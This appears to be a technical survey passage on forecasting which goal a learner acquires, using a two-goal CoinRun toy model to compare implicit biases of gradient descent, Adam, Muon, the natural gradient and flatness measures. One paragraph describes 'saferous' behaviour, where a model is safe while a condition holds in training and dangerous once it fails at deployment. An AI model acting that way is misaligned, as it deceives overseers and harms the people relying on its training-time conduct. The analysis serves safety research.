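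Many explanations always fit. Here are four for the CoinRun agent that jumped against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view.

| What the agent wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| To reach the right-hand end | Competently |
| To get the coin | Competently, except when the coin has moved |
| To stay away from the right-hand end | By doing the worst it can |
| Nothing | By following a fixed policy whatever the reward |

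Choosing the shortest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Any explanation that fits yields a program for the policy, which runs the planner on the reward function, so the shortest program for the policy is at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation. Conversely, a program for the policy can be turned into the explanation in the last row by adding a few bits that make the planner ignore the reward and set the reward to zero. The length of that explanation is therefore within a small constant of the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that the explanation people would accept is probably longer, since it also contains information about which actions are mistakes. This second step is a plausibility argument. Neither step requires a specially chosen programming language, because the constants are small in any language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

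This result doesn't prevent anyone from forecasting an agent's behaviour, since that requires only the policy. It does affect forecasts that first predict a simple reward function and then infer the behaviour from it. "Get the coin" implies nothing about where the agent will go until one specifies the planner. Shah and colleagues deal with this by assuming competence in their definition of a goal, which rules out the last three rows of the table regardless of how simple those explanations are.

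### Are simple models more likely to be right?

Two papers from 2026 accept that simplicity depends on the choice of language but respond differently. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) examines a popular explanation of why large neural networks do well on new data even when they fit their training data perfectly. On this explanation, training picks a simple function out of all those that fit.

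They object that the established theorems about performance on new data concern whole classes of models, like the two families in the modulo-19 example. These theorems depend on a class's capacity, roughly how flexibly its members can fit arbitrary data. A class with low capacity can consist entirely of complicated models. Counting parameters doesn't measure capacity reliably either. The family of curves y = sin(ax) has one adjustable parameter, a, but infinite capacity.

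Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that there is no fact about which individual models are simple until someone picks an encoding. They also know of no theorem that connects an individual model's simplicity to good performance on new data. The closest candidates are bounds based on how far one can compress a trained network. These bounds are informative only if the networks that fit the data compress well under a prior chosen in advance, which amounts to an assumption about the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues do not claim to have checked every result, and the absence of such a theorem from the literature they know does not show that none is possible.

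Their criticism is less relevant to forecasting than it may seem, because they ask why simple models should be right, while a forecaster needs to know whether a learner will end up with them. A learner can be strongly biased toward a certain kind of function even when the bias is useless. In linear regression, for example, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit nearest its starting point, whether or not that fit predicts well. A theorem of the missing kind might also fail to distinguish between two goals. If it concerned new examples from the same source as the training data, "get the coin" and "go right" would do equally well on them.

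They count the choice of language as part of the inductive bias. This does carry over, so anyone making a forecast based on small norms also has to justify their choice of parametrization.

### Accessibility from a vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that almost any preference can be described as a preference for simplicity. Given any probability distribution over strings, one can design a code that gives a string of probability P a length of about log₂(1/P) bits, so the most probable strings have the shortest codes and count as the "simplest". They propose measuring accessibility instead, meaning how many bits it takes to point to something from the information one already has. To convey the text of *Hamlet*, one may need to send the whole play, but a reader who owns a copy needs only the title.

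They call everything that a learner can consult its information vantage point, and model this as a universal machine U with read-only data q. The prior M^q(x) is the probability that a random program with access to q produces output beginning with x. If q contains an interpreter for a more convenient language, a program needs only the interpreter's address, so the choice of U matters much less. This also answers Müller's example of a machine rigged to favour a string of a million random bits. Anyone who builds that machine must already have the bits, so the string is already accessible to them.

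Their Theorem 3 compares M^q with any rival predictor. If p is the rival's code, then on every sequence x,

loss of M^q − loss of the rival ≤ I^q(p : x) + a constant.

The term I^q(p : x) measures how much the rival's code reveals about the data beyond what q already contains. It is the number of bits by which M^q's own loss on x would fall if p were added to the store:

I^q(p : x) = log₂ [M^{p,q}(x) / M^q(x)].

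The proof uses the fact that, with p in the store, a short fixed instruction is enough to run the rival. M^{p,q}(x) is therefore at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the rival gives to x, so the loss of M^{p,q} exceeds the rival's by at most a constant. The loss of M^{p,q} is also lower than that of M^q by exactly I^q(p : x) bits.

A rival predictor with next year's sports results in its code can beat M^q by a wide margin. But another of their theorems shows that a short program, even one that uses random numbers, can't be expected to produce code containing much more information about x than the program's own length. An engineer who knows only what is in q therefore has no dependable way to write a predictor much better than M^q.

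The guarantee needs no assumptions about the world, but it only bounds how much worse M^q can do than its accessible rivals. If the data has no discoverable pattern, they all predict badly. The theorem also applies only to the logarithmic loss, which lets a predictor hedge by giving probabilities. If the predictor has to commit to 0 or 1 each time, there is a sequence on which M^q gets every bit wrong, while at least one of "always 0" and "always 1" gets half or more of them right. The theorem also does not fill the gap that Sterkenburg and colleagues identified, because it limits the total loss of an average over all programs and does not show that the most accessible program that fits the data will be right about new cases.

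The theorem does not rule out a predictor favouring the wrong goal the first time it matters. Suppose a predictor must say where the reward is in each CoinRun level, and considers only two hypotheses. In its programming language, "at the right-hand end" takes 10 bits and "at the coin" takes 14, so the odds are 2^4, or 16 to 1, in favour of the right-hand end. Ordinary training levels do not change these odds, because the coin is always at the right-hand end. When the coin first moves and the reward turns out to be at the coin, the predictor has given this a probability of only 1/17. It loses about 4.1 bits and makes no further mistakes. This is well within the 14 bits that the theorem allows it to lose relative to a predictor that used the coin hypothesis from the start. An agent that had already stopped learning could go on making the same mistake in every level where the coin has moved.

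Forecasting a learned goal in this way requires knowing the learner's vantage point, which may differ a lot from the forecaster's. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that an untrained network's vantage point may consist of common computing operations, while a pretrained model's may include its training data or weights. This is a reason to expect the same training to produce different goals in different models. A language model trained on text about coins may need only a few bits to refer to one, whereas a network with random weights has to build a coin detector from scratch. But nobody can compute the exact program lengths, and Ebtekar and colleagues say the evidence that neural networks approximate M^q is preliminary.

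They also suggest a use for the theory that requires only a rough estimate of what M^q would do. Some image classifiers tell water birds from land birds by whether there is water in the background. If M^q would make the same mistake with the same information, a better general-purpose algorithm won't help, and the engineers need to supply more information. The CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins did this by including cases in which the two goals require different actions.

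Safety training raises the same difficulty. Ebtekar and colleagues define "saferous" behaviour, a concept similar to grue, as safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout training and stops holding at deployment, every safe response in training is also saferous. The number of extra bits needed to specify the exception depends on the vantage point, and may be very small for a model that can already detect the condition.

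## A two-goal learner whose choice changes with the scale of its inputs

Forecasts based on program length are hard to check, but a linear model with two weights is small enough to analyze completely. It can serve as a toy version of the CoinRun agent, and the goal it learns depends on the units of its inputs.

### Gradient descent and the smallest weights

The model receives two signals. The coin signal c is +1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left, and the edge signal e gives the direction of the end of the level in the same way. The first input is c multiplied by a scale a, and the second is e multiplied by a scale b. The output is

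f = w₁ac + w₂be,

and the agent moves right if f is positive and left if f is negative. In training the coin is always at the end of the level, so both signals equal the same s, which is +1 or −1. The target is s.

The agent's behaviour depends only on each weight multiplied by its scale. The effective weight of the coin is u₁ = aw₁, and that of the edge is u₂ = bw₂. The output in training is (u₁ + u₂)s, so every pair (u₁, u₂) with u₁ + u₂ = 1 fits the data perfectly. With (1, 0) the agent follows only the coin, and with (0, 1) it follows only the edge. If the coin and the edge are in opposite directions, the agent goes towards the one with the larger effective weight.

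With squared error, the loss is half the square of r = aw₁ + bw₂ − 1, and its gradient is r times the vector (a, b). Every step of gradient descent therefore runs along the direction (a, b). Starting from zero, the weights can only reach points of the form k(a, b), and such a point fits the data when k(a² + b²) = 1. Multiplying each weight by its scale gives the effective weights:

u₁ = a²/(a² + b²) and u₂ = b²/(a² + b²).

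This is also the fit with the smallest l2 norm, because all the other fits lie on a line through it at right angles to (a, b). Flatness can't distinguish the fits here, because the loss has the same curvature at all of them. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee et al., 2018) shows that for any linear model with this kind of loss, the fit that gradient descent reaches from zero does not depend on the step size, momentum or how the data is split into batches.

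If a = 3 and b = 1, the coin's effective weight is 0.9 and the edge's is 0.1, so the agent goes to the coin. If a = 1 and b = 3, it goes to the edge. Both versions of the model can represent the same functions of the two signals. The scale affects learning twice, because tripling an input triples the gradient for its weight, and each change in that weight then has three times the effect on the output. With scales 3 and 1, the coin's effective weight therefore grows nine times as fast as the edge's.

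Engineers often rescale inputs so that they all vary by the same amount. Here that would make a and b equal and give each goal 0.5. But rescaling would not equalize the goals in an image where the coin covers nine pixels and the edge covers one. If every pixel has scale 1, each of the ten weights ends at 0.1, and the coin again gets 0.9.

### Writing each weight as a square

With a = 3 and b = 1 unchanged, we can write the weights as squares, w₁ = v₁² and w₂ = v₂², and train v₁ and v₂ by gradient descent in tiny steps, as in the earlier example. This is equivalent to adding a layer, because in a two-layer linear network where each input has its own hidden unit, each input's weight is the product of two parameters that stay equal if they start equal. Adding depth can therefore reparametrize the same linear functions.

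By the chain rule, each weight now grows at a rate proportional to its own current size and to the scale of its input. If both weights start at 10⁻⁶, then at any later point

w₁ = 10⁻⁶e^(3T) and w₂ = 10⁻⁶e^T,

where T increases as training proceeds. The factor by which the coin's weight has grown is always the cube of the factor for the edge's weight. To fit the data, w₁ has to reach about 1/3, which is about 333,000 times its starting value. By then w₂ has grown by the cube root of that, about 69 times, to 0.00007. The effective weights are 0.99993 and 0.00007, which is very nearly the fit with the smallest l1 norm. Producing an output of 1 takes a weight of only 1/3 on the coin but a weight of 1 on the edge, so the smallest sum comes from using the coin alone.

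Mirror descent gives a general way to find such biases. It replaces the squared Euclidean distance in gradient descent with a distance built from another function, called the potential. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that if mirror descent on a linear model reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the perfect fit closest to its starting point, as measured by that distance. With tiny steps, gradient descent on v₁ and v₂ follows the same path as mirror descent on w₁ and w₂ with the potential w log w − w, summed over the weights. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) describes the same strategy for other methods, which is to find the potential that a method implicitly minimizes and use it to identify the solution.

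*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* gives an exact formula for the effect of the starting values, in a version that allows negative weights by writing each weight as the difference of two squares. If every parameter starts at α, training picks the fit that minimizes the sum over the weights of

α²q(w/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

The function q behaves like z² when z is small and more like |z| when z is large. In the two-goal learner, the edge gets about 0.10 if α is 1, 0.03 if α is 0.1, and 0.00007 if α is 0.001. When the parameters start large, their relative sizes also matter. If the edge's parameters start three times as large as the coin's, the two goals end up about equal.

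More layers strengthen the preference for a single input. With cubes in place of squares and the same starting weights of 10⁻⁶, the edge ends with only about 0.000003. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) explains that in classification, training for long enough leads to the small-start bias even if the parameters started large.

### Sign descent, Adam and Muon

Adam, a standard optimizer for language models, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. This largely cancels the gradient's size and leaves its sign. Sign descent, a simple stand-in for Adam, moves every weight by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the loss. In the two-goal learner with plain weights, both weights rise together from zero until 3w + w = 1. Each ends at 0.25, so the effective weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Of all the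 perfect fits, this one has the smallest l∞ norm, which is the size of the largest weight.

This match between a method and a norm does not always hold. Sign descent is a form of steepest descent, a family of methods that each measure steps by a chosen norm. Gunasekar and colleagues give a case with two training examples in which such a method does not reach the fit with the smallest norm, even with tiny steps. Their result for classification losses is cleaner. Under these losses, the weights grow forever and only their direction settles. If the steps are not too large, steepest descent then approaches the largest possible margin, which is the lowest score on any training example when the weights are scaled to norm 1.

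Adam itself also gives 0.75 and 0.25 here, because the coin's gradient is always three times the edge's, and dividing each by its own running magnitude cancels the factor of 3. Adam adds a small constant ε to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. If ε were much larger than the gradients, the divisor would be nearly the same for both weights, and the result would be close to gradient descent's 0.9 and 0.1.

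A single training run can pass from one regime to the other. Fan and Szepesvári (2026) proved in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* that with a small ε, Adam first nearly maximizes the l∞ margin and only much later approaches the largest l2 margin, after the gradients have become tiny. The time this takes grows as a power of 1/ε if the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of steps, and exponentially if it shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The default ε in PyTorch, a common software library, is 10⁻⁸, so most of the change could come long after training would normally have stopped. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) proves that batch size can matter too. On certain datasets, Adam reaches the l∞ solution if each step uses all the data and the l2 solution if each step uses one example.

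Muon, a newer optimizer, treats a layer's weights as a matrix. Any matrix is a sum of separate patterns of different strengths, and Muon gives all the patterns in an update roughly equal strength. The two-goal learner has a single row of weights, so each update has only one pattern, and Muon ends at 0.9 and 0.1, like gradient descent.

All these learners favour the coin when a = 3 and b = 1, but they can favour different signals if the edge signal arrives through several inputs. Suppose the coin signal has one input at scale 3 and each edge input has scale 1. The table gives the total effective weight of the edge.

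| Number of edge inputs | Gradient descent | Sign descent | Squared weights, starting at 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.00007 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.0007 |

Gradient descent divides the weight between the two goals in proportion to the sum of the squared scales of each goal's inputs, while sign descent uses the sum of the scales. The squared-weight learner puts nearly all its weight on the input with the largest scale. With five edge inputs, switching from gradient descent to sign descent changes the learned goal from the coin to the edge, even though the data and the available functions stay the same.

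### Turning the axes

Sign descent depends on both the units of the weights and the directions of the axes, while gradient descent depends only on the units. With one input per signal and scales a = 3 and b = 2, gradient descent gives the coin 0.69, and sign descent gives it 0.60. Rotating the axes by 30 degrees makes the trainable parameters p = 0.87w₁ + 0.5w₂ and q = −0.5w₁ + 0.87w₂. Gradient descent still gives the coin 0.69. Sign descent raises p and q equally, which mostly raises w₂, so the coin gets 0.29, the edge gets 0.71, and the agent now goes to the edge.

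*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) found the same kind of dependence in transformers. Attention scores depend on two weight matrices only through their product, so rotating both matrices together leaves the function unchanged. Singh trained pairs of transformers that started as the same function and differed only by such a rotation. Gradient descent kept each pair functionally identical, apart from rounding errors. Adam made them diverge at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their two matrices differed by 56%. That figure compares weights, so it does not measure how differently the two transformers would behave on new inputs.

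In another experiment, Singh tested nine optimizers on recovering a hidden matrix from too few measurements to determine it. The matrix was a combination of only three patterns. At their best learning rates, the four optimizers that are unaffected by rotating the coordinates had errors of at most 0.313, and the five that work coordinate by coordinate, including Adam, had errors of at least 0.337. But being unaffected by rotation does not guarantee a low error, since another method Singh designed also has this property and its error was 0.61, worse than Adam's.

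A forecaster can't dismiss Adam's usual axes as arbitrary, because they help Adam train faster. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Zhang and colleagues (2024) randomly rotated all the parameters together during training, which slowed Adam by 16% on the language model GPT-2 and by 96% on an image transformer. But GPT-2 trained faster with rotations calculated from the gradients than with the usual axes.

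### Does the natural gradient remove the dependence?

The natural gradient seems to remove the dependence on scale because it measures a step by how much the model's outputs change, whatever the units of the weights. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. For the two-goal learner with squared error, a = 3 and b = 1, the rows of the Fisher matrix are (9, 3) and (3, 1).

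This Fisher matrix has no inverse. If w₁ rises by 1 and w₂ falls by 3, the coin's effective weight rises by 3 and the edge's falls by 3. This step trades one goal for the other without changing any output on the training data, so the matrix assigns it a length of zero. The natural gradient therefore determines how the training error falls, but not how much of the progress goes to each goal.

A common mathematical fix is the pseudoinverse, which picks the shortest step that has the required effect on the training outputs. Length is measured in the current coordinates, so the result is 0.9 and 0.1 if the parameters are w₁ and w₂, but 0.5 and 0.5 if they are the effective weights u₁ and u₂. Engineers more often use damping, which adds a small positive number to each diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix to make it invertible. In this example, damping gives the same two results, however small the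 added number is. Converting the damped metric along with the coordinates, as Kristiadi and colleagues propose, would make the two results agree, but then the coordinates in which the damping was first chosen would determine the goal.

These results are compatible with known invariance theorems. *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* (2022) gives conditions under which a step computed with a generalized inverse moves the model as the natural gradient on the model itself would. *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017) calls the method "nearly" invariant when there are surplus parameters. In the two-goal learner, the outputs on the training data follow the same path in both coordinate systems, and the goals differ only on other data. Large steps can also change the result, even with an invertible metric. Gunasekar and colleagues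 used a model with two weights and one training example, much like this one, and found that natural gradient descent with a varying metric reached different fits for different step sizes.

A more promising repair is to calculate the Fisher matrix from levels in which the coin and the edge vary independently. This needs no labels, because for squared error the matrix depends only on the inputs. The matrix now has an inverse, and each goal gets 0.5 whatever a and b are. But if the edge is out of view in half of these levels, so that its signal is 0 there, changing the edge's weight affects fewer outputs and counts as a shorter step. The coin then gets 1/3 and the edge 2/3. The units no longer matter, but someone has to decide which new levels to include and how often.

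### From two weights to a network

In 2020, Noam Razin and Nadav Cohen showed that training some models does not minimize any norm. In their example, a learner fits a 2 × 2 matrix whose off-diagonal entries should be 1 and whose bottom-right entry should be 0, with nothing known about the top-left entry. The learner writes the matrix as a product of two matrices and adjusts both by gradient descent in tiny steps. If the two factors start suitably matched, the determinant of their product never changes sign.

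The determinant is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the off-diagonal ones. Suppose it starts positive. As training succeeds, the off-diagonal product approaches 1 and the bottom-right entry approaches 0, so the top-left entry has to grow without limit for the determinant to stay positive. Every norm of the matrix therefore goes to infinity, even though matrices with small norms could fit the data perfectly. Meanwhile, the matrix approaches rank 1, where every row is a multiple of the same row. This outcome can be described as a preference for low rank, but not as a preference for a small norm of any kind.

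For networks with nonlinear units, proofs exist only for special cases. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) analyzed a two-layer network that separates clusters of points in a plane. Under their assumptions, gradient descent learns a straight boundary, while sign descent learns a bent one that is closer to the best possible boundary. They also trained networks on images of handwritten digits in which the colour of a corner patch revealed the correct answer. When they switched the colours at test time, the network trained with Adam was right 86% of the time, compared with 66.6% for one trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses small random batches.

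Whether Adam learns a richer solution also depends on the axes. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, rotated the same clusters of points by less than six degrees, and Adam then learned a straight boundary that was worse than gradient descent's. When they trained Adam in axes calculated from the gradients, it learned a bent boundary again, whatever the rotation.

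Signal strength also matters in networks. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added one bright pixel to images of handwritten digits. The pixel's position was different for each digit, so either the shape or the pixel was enough to identify the digit. On test images where the two disagreed, a network trained with SGD mostly classified by shape, while one trained with Muon mostly classified by the pixel.

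They then varied the brightness of the pixel, which plays the role of b in the two-goal learner. With a faint pixel, SGD reached higher accuracy than Muon on images without the pixel, and with a bright one Muon did better. They suggest that SGD learns the strongest pattern first, which helps if that pattern is the shape and hurts if it is the pixel, while Muon learns both at about the same rate. This would also explain why SGD did worse than Adam on the coloured patches. But the explanation is qualitative, so unlike the formula for the two-goal learner, it does not give the brightness at which the network's preference will change.

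## Flat and sharp minima under a change of coordinates

Norms describe where gradient descent ends in some linear models, but for larger networks many researchers have looked to flatness instead. They call flat minima simple because of an argument about description length.

### Fewer bits for the weights

To keep a trained network's error on the training data below a given limit, its weights must be specified to many decimal places at a sharp minimum, where a small rounding error raises the training error a lot, but only to a few digits at a flat one. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, concluded that flat minima have shorter descriptions and so should generalize better.

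To count the bits, they drew a box around the weights, with its edges parallel to the weight axes, so that every point inside had an acceptable error. If the box extends Δ on either side of a weight, specifying that weight takes −log Δ bits, and specifying the network takes the sum over all its weights. Their training algorithm lowers this total along with the error. They tested it on classifying points by whether the horizontal coordinate was above zero, given 200 noisy examples. Because of the noise, every classifier gets at least 9.27% of new points wrong. In ten runs, ordinary training ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above this minimum, and the new method ended at most 0.25 points above it. The new method also shut down all but one of the hidden units and ignored the irrelevant vertical coordinate.

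But −log Δ is the correct number of bits only under a particular code. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp give the number of bits for a rounded weight as −log p, where p is the probability that the code assigns to that value. For this to depend on Δ alone, the code must assign the same probability to an interval of width 0.1 near 0 as near 100. If the code instead assigned equal probability to equal ratios, the number of bits would depend on precision relative to the weight's size, which amounts to drawing the box around the logarithms of the weights. In *Flat Minima* (1997), a longer account of the method, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber stressed that they did not need to pick a "good" prior distribution for the weights, but they still made a choice of this kind when they chose the axes for the box.

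### The same function at different sharpness

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that the usual measures of flatness can change while the function the network computes stays the same. They examined the volume of the connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays within ε of its value at the minimum, the size of the Hessian, measured by its largest eigenvalue or its trace, and the largest rise in the loss within a distance ε of the minimum.

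A single ReLU unit is enough to see the problem. Let its incoming weight be u and its outgoing weight v, both positive, so that it multiplies positive inputs by uv. If the only training example has input 1 and target 1, the loss is

L = ½(uv − 1)².

All points with uv = 1 fit perfectly and give the same function. The Hessian at each of these points has one nonzero eigenvalue, u² + v², which is the sharpness. It is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Raising v by 0.01 increases uv by 0.1 at (10, 0.1), ten times as much as at (1, 1).

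The same rescaling works on whole layers. If we multiply the first layer's weights by α and divide the second layer's by α, the curvature in the first layer's weights falls by a factor of α² and the curvature in the second layer's rises by the same factor. Dinh and colleagues used this to prove that any minimum with a nonzero Hessian can be rescaled into an equivalent one whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is as large as we like. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once, so the problem remains even if we count a valley with a few steep sides as flat.

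Rescaling changes the largest nearby rise in the loss just as easily. At (1, 1), moving a distance of 0.1 raises the loss by at most about 0.01. At (0.1, 10), moving the same distance can reach (0, 10), where the unit always outputs zero and the loss is 0.5.

Volume fails for the opposite reason, because it is infinite at every minimum. Suppose we accept any loss up to 0.005, so uv can range from 0.9 to 1.1. The acceptable region between u = 1 and u = 10 has an area of 0.46. The region between u = 10 and u = 100 is thinner but longer and has the same area, as does the region for every further factor of ten. The proof for whole networks similarly rescales a small box of acceptable weights to produce infinitely many separate boxes of the same volume or, if the two layers have different numbers of weights, a single box as large as we like. Volume can rank minima only if large weights count for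 less, for example under a prior.

In this example, the rescaling does not change the bit count from Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's box, because one edge grows by the same factor as the other shrinks. But if the unit has three incoming weights and one outgoing weight, multiplying the incoming weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 makes three edges ten times longer and one ten times shorter. This lowers the bit count by 6.6 without changing the function.

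### Reversing a ranking without any symmetry

Dinh and colleagues also gave an argument that applies even to models without a rescaling symmetry. At a minimum of the loss, changing coordinates turns the Hessian H into JᵀHJ, where J holds the derivatives of the old coordinates with respect to the new ones. Suppose a model has one positive parameter θ and two minima, with curvature 1 at θ = 1 and curvature 4 at θ = 3. If we use θ² as the parameter instead, the curvatures become 0.25 and 0.11, so the minimum that was sharper is now flatter. Unlike the points on the curve uv = 1, these minima can represent different functions, in which case the change of coordinates reverses which function counts as simpler.

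Measuring how sensitive the function is to its inputs, instead of its weights, would have the same problem, because the result depends on the coordinates used for the inputs.

These arguments do not show that training ever reaches the very sharp copies, and Dinh and colleagues accepted that, among the minima training does find, flatter ones tend to generalize better. Flatness could therefore still help predict how well the weights from a standard training run generalize.

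### Measures that rescaling does not change

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, tried to repair earlier flatness measures by multiplying the curvature in a layer's weights by the squared norm of those weights. Doubling one layer's weights and halving another's divides the first layer's curvature by four and multiplies its squared norm by four, so the product stays the same. In the example above, the measure for u is u²v², which is 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

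They trained a small image classifier 144 times, with different starting weights and batch sizes. In the last hidden layer, the trace-based version of the measure correlated at 0.91 with the gap between test and training error. Randomly rescaling the layers did not change this correlation, but after the rescaling, measures based on the Hessian alone correlated only very weakly with the gap.

Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, cite work by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which even sharpness measures that are unaffected by rescaling failed to capture the relationship with generalization. They also question the usual explanation for why flatness should help, which treats the test loss as the training loss shifted slightly sideways, a shift that would raise the loss more at a sharp minimum. Nothing guarantees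 that the two losses are related in this way. And under cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, large weights can make a minimum look flat even when the network generalizes poorly. Chen and colleagues propose that sharpness is more closely related to how much a network compresses small differences between inputs.

Even a perfect correlation would not separate "get the coin" from "go right", which do equally well on new levels of the original design.

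In the two-goal learner, an invariant measure can still depend on the units of the inputs or fail to distinguish the goals. With plain weights and scales of 3 for the coin and 1 for the edge, Petzka and colleagues' layer measure is 1.1 for the fit that uses only the coin and 10 for the fit that uses only the edge. As they point out, in linear regression this measure is a multiple of the squared norm, so it still depends on the units of the inputs. They also defined a measure, wᵀHw for the weights w entering a unit, that stays the same when each weight is rescaled separately and so doesn't depend on the units. In the two-goal learner, this second measure can't distinguish the goals because it equals the square of the output on the training data, which is 1 for every perfect fit.

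In *On the Curvature of the Loss Landscape*, Pouplin, Roy and colleagues (2023) treated the loss as a curved surface and measured its scalar curvature. At a minimum, this equals tr(H)² − tr(H²), where H is the Hessian and tr is the trace. They argue that a flatness measure should not be invariant under reparametrization, because each parameter space has its own geometry. In one demonstration, a network with a scalar curvature of about 430 withstood random changes to its weights better than one with about 610. But the scalar curvature is zero whenever the Hessian has only one nonzero eigenvalue, as it does at every perfect fit in both small models here.

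### Carrying the metric along

Kristiadi and colleagues found a general way to make sharpness independent of the coordinates. They replace the Hessian H with G⁻¹H, where G is the matrix that represents the metric. When the coordinates change, H and G transform in the same way, so the eigenvalues, trace and determinant of G⁻¹H don't change. The table applies this to the one-parameter model, with G = 1 in the original coordinate θ.

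| Minimum | H in θ | H in θ² | G converted to θ² | G⁻¹H in either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| θ = 3 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.028 | 4 |

With the metric converted, the minimum at 1 is flatter in both coordinate systems. But suppose another person starts from θ² and sets G = 1 there. They get 0.25 and 0.11, and will get the same two numbers in θ if they convert their metric correctly. Both people now have an invariant measure, but they disagree about which minimum is flatter, because the answer now depends on the choice of G instead of the choice of coordinates. Kristiadi and colleagues allow any positive-definite metric, meaning one that gives every nonzero step a positive length, and say they aim for consistency, not a better predictor of generalization.

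They also leave symmetry to future work. With the Euclidean metric, sharpness is still 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). A metric that measures each step as a fraction of the weight's current size would give 2 at both points, but it is undefined when a weight is zero, which happens when the two-goal learner uses only the coin.

In one application, the paper compares optimizers, treating ordinary gradient descent as using the Euclidean metric and Adam as using a metric built from the squares of past gradients. Measured with these metrics, Adam's minima are much sharper than SGD's. This result does not depend on the coordinates, but each optimizer's minima are measured with a different metric, so the metrics may account for part of the difference.

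### The metric that gradient descent uses

A forecaster can't choose G freely, because the optimizer already uses one. Plain gradient descent measures its steps with the Euclidean metric in whatever parameters the code adjusts, and this limits how sharp its final minimum can be.

Near a minimum, each step multiplies the distance along the steepest direction by

1 − (step size × sharpness).

If the sharpness is more than 2 divided by the step size, this factor is below −1, so every step overshoots by more than the last. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent can't settle where the sharpness exceeds 20, so on the curve uv = 1 it can settle only where u is between about 0.22 and 4.47. At (1, 1) the factor is 0.8, and small errors shrink. At (10, 0.1) the factor is about −9. If a run starts nearby at (10, 0.11), the product uv goes from 1.1 to about 0.1, then to about 9.1, and the run soon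 diverges.

All the points on that curve give the same function, so here the limit affects only the weights. The limit can affect the learned function when even the flattest copy of a candidate function is too sharp. Anyone using flatness in a forecast should therefore compare the flattest copy of each candidate function, in the parameters that the optimizer adjusts. Rescaling can't change that comparison, because it only moves between copies of the same function. For optimizers such as Adam, Kristiadi and colleagues cite a recommendation to include the optimizer's own metric when measuring sharpness.

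### The flatter goal and the faster one

With plain weights, every perfect fit of the two-goal learner is equally sharp (3² + 1² = 10). With squared weights, the sharpness at a perfect fit is

4(9w₁ + w₂),

where w₁ is the coin's weight and w₂ the edge's. The coin-only fit has w₁ = 1/3 and sharpness 12. The edge-only fit has w₂ = 1 and sharpness 4, the lowest of any perfect fit.

| Trainable parameters | Coin only | Edge only |
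|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10 | 10 |
| Square roots of the weights | 12 | 4 |
| Square roots, with the coin's in units a tenth as large | 0.12 | 4 |

In the second row, gradient descent with tiny steps and small starting weights gives the coin nearly all the effective weight, although flatness would predict the edge. A parameter with a strong effect on the output gets a large gradient and grows quickly, and the same strong effect makes the loss steep once the parameter has grown. In this model, each weight's proportional growth rate early in training equals its sharpness, which is 12 for the coin and 4 for the edge. In the third row, both values for the coin fall to 0.12. Gradient descent from a small start would then favor the edge, while flatness would predict the coin.

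Larger steps can change the outcome in the second row. With a step size of 0.3, the limit on sharpness is about 6.7, and every fit that gives the coin more than a third of the effective weight is sharper than that. If training settles at this step size, the agent goes to the edge when the two goals conflict.

### Noise in the labels

Label noise can also make training favour flat minima. The programmer adds fresh random noise to the target at every step, so the weights never quite settle. Li, Wang and Arora (2021) explain in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* that the noise keeps pushing the weights off the set of perfect fits, and gradient descent keeps pulling them back. Over many steps, the curvature of the loss turns this back-and-forth into a slow, steady drift along the set towards a lower Hessian trace. The speed of the drift is proportional to the square of the step size,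 so with small steps it takes a very long time to matter.

In the two-goal learner, the trace equals the sharpness, so label noise pushes the agent from the coin towards the edge. *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation* (Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion, 2022) derives equations for models with squared weights that show this change in detail. Without noise, the growth formulas given earlier keep the ratio w₁/w₂³ constant, at 10¹² if both weights start at 10⁻⁶. With label noise, the random pushes cancel out of this ratio, leaving a steady exponential decline. The edge overtakes the coin when the ratio has fallen to about 1.3. With a step size of 0.01 and noise of ±1 in the target, this takes roughly 11,000 steps. With noise of ±0.1, it takes about a hundred times as many.

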